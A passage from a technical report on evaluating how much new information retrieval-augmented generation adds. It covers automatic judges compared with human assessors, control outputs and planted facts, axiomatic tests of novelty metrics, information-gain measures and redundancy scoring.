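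Sentence support needs a second score beside it because it does not measure coverage. In one English run, the automatic judge found that 97% of the sentences had support, but that the run covered less than 1% of the nuggets. Lawrie and colleagues planned a task for 2026 in which systems write the questions a report should answer, which would directly test whether they can identify what matters.

The main RAG track at TREC also measures completeness and citation support. Its inputs are multi-sentence descriptions of what a user wants to know, rather than documents the user has read (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

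### How well a model can replace the assessors

Human assessors are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues built an automatic judge for DRAGUN from the language model gpt-oss-120b. Its prompt contains the assessors' instructions, the article, the rubric and two reports that people had already labelled. The model then labels each rubric answer for a new report.

They compared the judge with people on 26 runs, leaving out the two that supplied the examples. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.872. Ignoring ties, the judge therefore agreed with people about which run was better in roughly 94% of pairs. Some pairs were easy to order, since almost a third of all pairs compared one of the five prompt-printing runs with a run from another team or system.

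The judge chose the same label as the assessor for 86.7% of individual answers, but a judge that always answered "none" would have matched about as often because people used that label so much. Kappa was only 0.50. Zhang and colleagues also report a score of 0.85 on AC1, the measure they prefer when one label dominates. But given the label shares for all 28 runs, always answering "none" would give an AC1 of about 0.86, so kappa is more informative here.

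The judge can therefore help developers rank systems over many articles, where some of its errors cancel out, but it is less reliable for checking whether a single report supplied a particular fact. The organisers did not validate its scores for contradiction because those scores were too low to distinguish the runs.

RAGTIME's automatic judge, which uses Llama 3 70B, matched human rankings less well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.549 for nugget coverage and 0.622 for a score that combines coverage with sentence support. It also gave much higher scores than people did. The run that people credited with 22.7% of the nuggets got 49.8% from the judge, so automatic coverage scores are not comparable with human ones.

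## Control outputs and tests of the metrics themselves

A low score for added information could mean that the search returned nothing new, that the model ignored new information in the results, or that the metric missed new information in the output. Developers can distinguish between the first two causes by changing only the model's input. They can test the metric on texts whose correct scores they know.

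### Three inputs for the same model

The basic comparison keeps the model, instruction and target documents fixed and varies only the passages in the prompt. The model first gets each target document alone, then with the passages the search returned, and finally with passages a person chose because they contain relevant new facts.

The evaluator counts the added claims in each output and should check all the outputs against the same pool of passages. Otherwise, the same true claim from the model's memory would count as a hallucination in the target-only output and as added information in another output whose passages happened to support it. The table uses invented averages to show how to read some possible results.

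| Target only | Retrieved passages | Chosen passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | The model can add information, but the search does not supply it in a usable form |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The model does not use new passages, or the instruction does not lead it to |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | Search and generation both work |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | The model adds facts from memory, and the passages make no difference |
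| 3 | 1 | 5 | The retrieved passages displace facts that the model would otherwise have added |

The chosen passages should match the retrieved ones in number and length, or the model may do better with them only because they are easier to read. The second row also doesn't show how good the search was, since a model that ignores its passages would score 0 even with good ones. To judge the search, the evaluator has to check the retrieved passages for new facts.

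The evaluator can make the test more precise by planting an invented fact in one passage, such as "Volder recalled 312 buses in March because of a faulty battery seal". No model can have learned this fact in training, so if it appears in an output, the model must have taken it from the passage. Ross and colleagues used fictional events for the same reason.

An evaluator who puts the passage in the collection rather than the prompt can also test each step of the system. Suppose that, for 100 target documents, the search finds the planted passage for 60, the trimming step keeps it for 30, and the output mentions the fact for 24. The steps succeed on 60%, 50% and 80% of the passages that reach them, so fixing the trimming step would help most. The planted fact has to matter to the reader, because leaving out a trivial detail is not a failure.

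Nobody appears to have run this full comparison on an enrichment task. In the closest study, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten models write 45,000 research ideas, either from a topic alone or from a topic and eight papers chosen by one of five search methods.

In the main comparison, which used four of the models, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five search methods increased variety by 10.2% to 18.1%. Average novelty changed little, so retrieval affected which ideas the models wrote more than how new they were. But the models had no target document to restate, and no person chose papers for them, so the study cannot show whether search or generation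 causes restatement.

Wang and colleagues also removed the papers from the prompt one at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the finished text changed. In 79.3% of ideas, just one or two papers had the largest influence on all four parts of the idea, from its motivation to its plan for testing. An evaluator could remove the target document in the same way to see whether it influences an output more than the retrieved passages do. The evaluator would have to vary the order of the texts, because even after shuffling, the first paper shown had 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

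### Four outputs with known scores

Before trusting a metric, an evaluator can run it on four control outputs that add no information: a summary of the target document, a paraphrase of it, true but irrelevant text, and relevant but invented text. A fifth output, for comparison, contains only useful additions. A sound measure of added information should score the fifth output highest and the four controls close to zero.

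The table shows how five scores would behave if the software that computes them made no mistakes. The summary copies sentences from the target, and a retrieved passage supports the irrelevant text.

| Output | New trigrams | Embedding distance from the target | Share of new claims | Faithfulness | Added-information rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful additions | High | Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary | Low | Low | 0 | 1 | 0 |
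| Paraphrase | High | Low | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True but irrelevant | High | High | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevant but invented | High | Medium | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the added-information rate ranks the outputs correctly. Every other score is at least as high for one or more of the controls as for the useful additions. Multiplying the share of new claims by faithfulness would fail only on the irrelevant text, so the metric still needs a test of relevance.

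The added-information rate passes these tests by definition, but the software that computes it makes mistakes, and the controls show which step is responsible. For example, if the paraphrase scores high, the comparison with the target is at fault. If the invented text scores high, the problem is probably in the support check.

This works only if each control fails for the intended reason. Irrelevant text without a source would fail the support check, so it would never test the judgement of relevance. To avoid this, the evaluator can take a passage from another article's search results and include it in the prompt. For the invented text, the evaluator can change the key facts in a useful addition, for example by replacing "battery" with "brake" in "Volder recalled an earlier model over battery faults". All five outputs should be about the same length. The evaluator can repeat the test on many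 target documents and report how often the useful additions outscore each control.

An overall quality score might instead rank the invented text last among the controls, because a false claim about a recall could mislead readers, while a summary only wastes their time.

### The axiomatic benchmark

Another way to test a metric is to keep the output the same and change the text it is compared with. Liu and Zhai did this for metrics of scientific novelty, in the benchmark where NovAScore often missed copied papers. They took 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, scored each one against a pool of earlier papers in its area, then changed the pool and scored it again.

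The benchmark uses three axioms. A paper's novelty score should fall when the pool covers more of its content, rise when the pool becomes less relevant to it, and fall when the pool consists of later work. The test checks only the direction of the change, so nobody has to decide how novel the paper is.

The first axiom concerns repetition. Liu and Zhai tested it by adding an exact copy or a paraphrase of a paper to the pool. For partial copies, software split the paper's title and abstract into about seven claims, reworded them, and added some or all of them to other papers in the pool, one claim per paper. In another version, all the claims went into a single paper. The paper's novelty score should fall after these additions, and the table gives the percentage of papers for which it did.

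| Metric and method | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, spread out | All claims in one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin: distance to the nearest embedding | 100 | 99 | 66 | 79 |
| RND: density of nearby embeddings | 99 | 97 | 53 | 60 |
| SemNovel: distances on a two-dimensional map | 43 | 40 | 51 | 46 |
| FastTextLOF: how unusual the title is | 52 | 50 | – | – |
| NovAScore: entailment of claims | 73 | 49 | 43 | 51 |
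| AI Scientist judge: LLM with a literature search | 70 | 73 | 50 | 59 |
| RAG-Novelty: LLM rating from 1 to 10 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| ARC: overlap of keywords and titles | 100 | 60 | 2 | 12 |

The AI Scientist judge was tested on only three of the ten areas. FastTextLOF uses only titles, so the tests with planted claims do not apply to it. Random scores would pass about half the time. Some metrics did worse than that because an unchanged score counts as a failure, and RAG-Novelty's rating stayed the same for more than half of the papers.

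Even the embedding metrics that detected whole copies often missed cases where only a few claims were repeated. NovAScore did worse. When the pool contained a quarter of a paper's claims, the paper's score fell for only 43% of papers, stayed the same for 32% and rose for 25%.

Two other systems do not give scores, so Liu and Zhai tested them differently. One ranks papers in a tournament where a model compares them in pairs. A paper usually dropped in rank when a copy of it joined the tournament, but it dropped about as often when an unrelated paper joined. The other, OpenNovelty, compares claims with earlier papers and cites its evidence. In a test on 100 papers, it identified every exact copy, 96% to 100% of paraphrases, and 76% to 78% of cases where the claims were spread across several papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 unchanged pools. This suggests that detailed comparison of claims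 can work, although OpenNovelty used about half a million tokens per paper.

Real overlap was harder to detect than planted copies. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the nearest-embedding score in only 25% of cases. That score changes only if the added paper becomes the nearest one, and the named papers' median rank was eighth.

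### From research papers to RAG output

Evaluators can apply the same method to RAG output. For example, they could leave output B unchanged and add a sentence about Volder's recall to the Eastmere article. Output B's restatement rate should then rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and its added-information rate should fall from 0.3 to 0.2. If a metric doesn't change, it has missed the repetition. Evaluators could also reword the added sentence, or split the fact between two paragraphs, to see how much variation the metric can handle.

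The pass rates may not apply to enrichment tasks. The scientific metrics were tested on finding repetition in pools of papers, and most pools had over a thousand. An enrichment task has one target document, which is often short enough for an LLM judge to read in full. The test with all the claims in one paper is the most similar to an enrichment task, but that paper was still one of many in the pool.

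The axiom about relevance only partly carries over. Suppose the evaluator replaced the Eastmere article with one about gardening. Output B would no longer repeat its target, so a novelty score should rise. But a report of a bus recall would not help someone reading about gardening, so the added-information rate should fall to 0.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether new claims are true. Liu and Zhai note that a system could pass every test and still judge novelty poorly. They could not remove what the LLM judges had learned in training, so in an enrichment task, a judge might treat a well-known fact as old even though the target document lacks it.

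### Information gain for the model

Several RAG studies measure information gain, but they mean a gain for the model rather than the reader. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) defines the gain from a passage $d$ as

$$\mathrm{DIG}(d\mid x)=p(y\mid x,d)-p(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer, and $p$ is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from the probabilities of its tokens. The gain is positive if the passage makes the model more confident in the correct answer.

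Suppose a model learned about Volder's recall in training but has no information about the council's vote. With the article left out of the prompt, two passages might give these results:

| Question and passage | Confidence without the passage | Confidence with it | Gain | New to the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has Volder recalled a bus? A report of the recall | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |
| How did the council vote? A second report of the vote | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | No |

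The measure favours the passage that repeats the article, because the model's knowledge differs from the reader's. A gain near zero is also ambiguous, since the passage may be irrelevant or the model may already be able to answer without it. *InfoGain-RAG* scored passages for 110,000 quiz questions and found that about 1.2 million passages had almost no gain and 70,000 had a large positive gain.

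*Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures gain without the correct answer. The method calculates how uncertain the model is about each next token and treats a passage as useful if it reduces the average uncertainty. In one setting with several passages per question, choosing passages this way improved a measure of word overlap with the correct answers by about 12% to 20% and cut the input by 76% to 79%. But a model can become more certain about a restatement or an error, so lower uncertainty is not evidence of added information.

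Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) compare the quality of whole answers written with and without retrieval in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*. Retrieval improved average quality on all three question sets, but it made the answer worse for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. An enrichment evaluation that reported only the average number of added claims could hide similar losses.

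Evaluators could make information gain better reflect what a reader learns by including the target document in both prompts and asking about a planted fact. A second report of the vote would then produce almost no gain, because the target document already gives the result. A high gain for the planted fact would show that the model can find it when asked, but not that the model would include it in a report.

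### LLM judges of novelty

Recent LLM judges sometimes agree with experts as closely as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, two of them about novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 between experts. Weaker judges agreed less, with a correlation of 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

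*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for complete research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge and five experts compared each of ten pairs of reports. The judge matched 68% of the individual expert verdicts, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The verdicts were also based on several criteria, so they are weak evidence about novelty alone.

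*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports less favourable results. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with human judgements on any quality, and LLM judges often gave ideas nearly identical middling scores. The results may differ from those in *InsightPro* because of stronger models or different ideas and instructions.

The judge's comparison text also matters. Wang and colleagues had three doctoral students rate 20 ideas and compared their ratings with an LLM judge's. The correlation was 0.680 for novelty relative to the papers supplied to the model and 0.504 for novelty relative to the wider literature. The sample is small, but the first task is closer to judging enrichment, where the judge compares an output with a known document.

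*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares LLM judges with experts. The researchers used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 published papers, and had models write alternatives from the papers' background literature. The LLM judges rated the models' questions as more novel, while the experts preferred those from the published papers.

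Part of the judges' preference may come from the scoring, which compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from the paper. If all six were equally good and their scores varied at random without ties, a generated question would come first 83% of the time. However, the experts found that many generated questions were narrow or stayed too close to one source. LLM judges often missed these flaws unless Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about them explicitly. In an enrichment task, it may likewise help to ask a judge whether the target document already contains a claim, rather than whether the claim is novel.

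Agreement with people can also be misleading. Liu and Zhai compared eight metrics with conference reviewers' ratings of technical novelty for 200 papers. RAG-Novelty had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, and none of the others exceeded 0.18. Yet RAG-Novelty was the metric that failed to lower its score for 72% of exact copies. Its correlation barely changed when the researchers replaced each paper's information about similar papers with that of another paper, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. RAG-Novelty was apparently measuring how good the papers were, and reviewers tend to rate good papers as novel. An LLM judge could give a well-written summary of the Eastmere article a high score for the same reason, so it needs to be tested on the control outputs even if it agrees with people.

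### Repetition within a report

Some evaluations of long reports include a redundancy score, but it usually measures whether a report repeats itself. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides a report into paragraphs and has GPT-4o compare them in pairs. Each pair gets a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means no repetition, and the report's score is the average. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates redundancy within and between reports.

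On 120 reports, GPT-4o's redundancy scores differed from the average of three experts' scores by 0.31 points. Fan and colleagues had adjusted the prompt to match the experts on those same reports, so the small difference is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. The scores also vary little between systems. In their comparison of four commercial products, the averages ran from 3.15 for Gemini to 3.71 for Perplexity, a range of 0.56. In another test, which used scores for general quality as well as redundancy, the automatic scores put three reports in the same order as the experts did for 61.11% of requests, compared with 17% by chance.

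A report that restated a different part of the Eastmere article in each paragraph could score a perfect 4. Averaging over pairs can also hide repetition. A report with ten paragraphs has 45 pairs, so if one paragraph duplicated another and no other pair overlapped, the report would still score 3.91.

A rubric for novelty can have the same gap. *AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a report-writing model partly on an LLM judge's novelty ratings from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text keeps strictly to the user's initial intent, and a 5 means it adds many relevant new aspects beyond that intent. If a reader asked only what to know about Volder, a report could earn credit for repeating the article's account of the council vote, because the request did not mention the vote. A report that answered the question with only new facts about Volder might get a 1.

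Both methods would measure restatement more directly if the judge also saw the target document. With the rubric, the judge could look for relevant aspects that the document lacks, and with the pairwise method, it could compare each paragraph with the document instead of with other paragraphs. A ten-paragraph report would then need ten comparisons instead of 45, and each restated paragraph would affect a tenth of the score. Paragraphs that mix old and new claims would still need a finer check.
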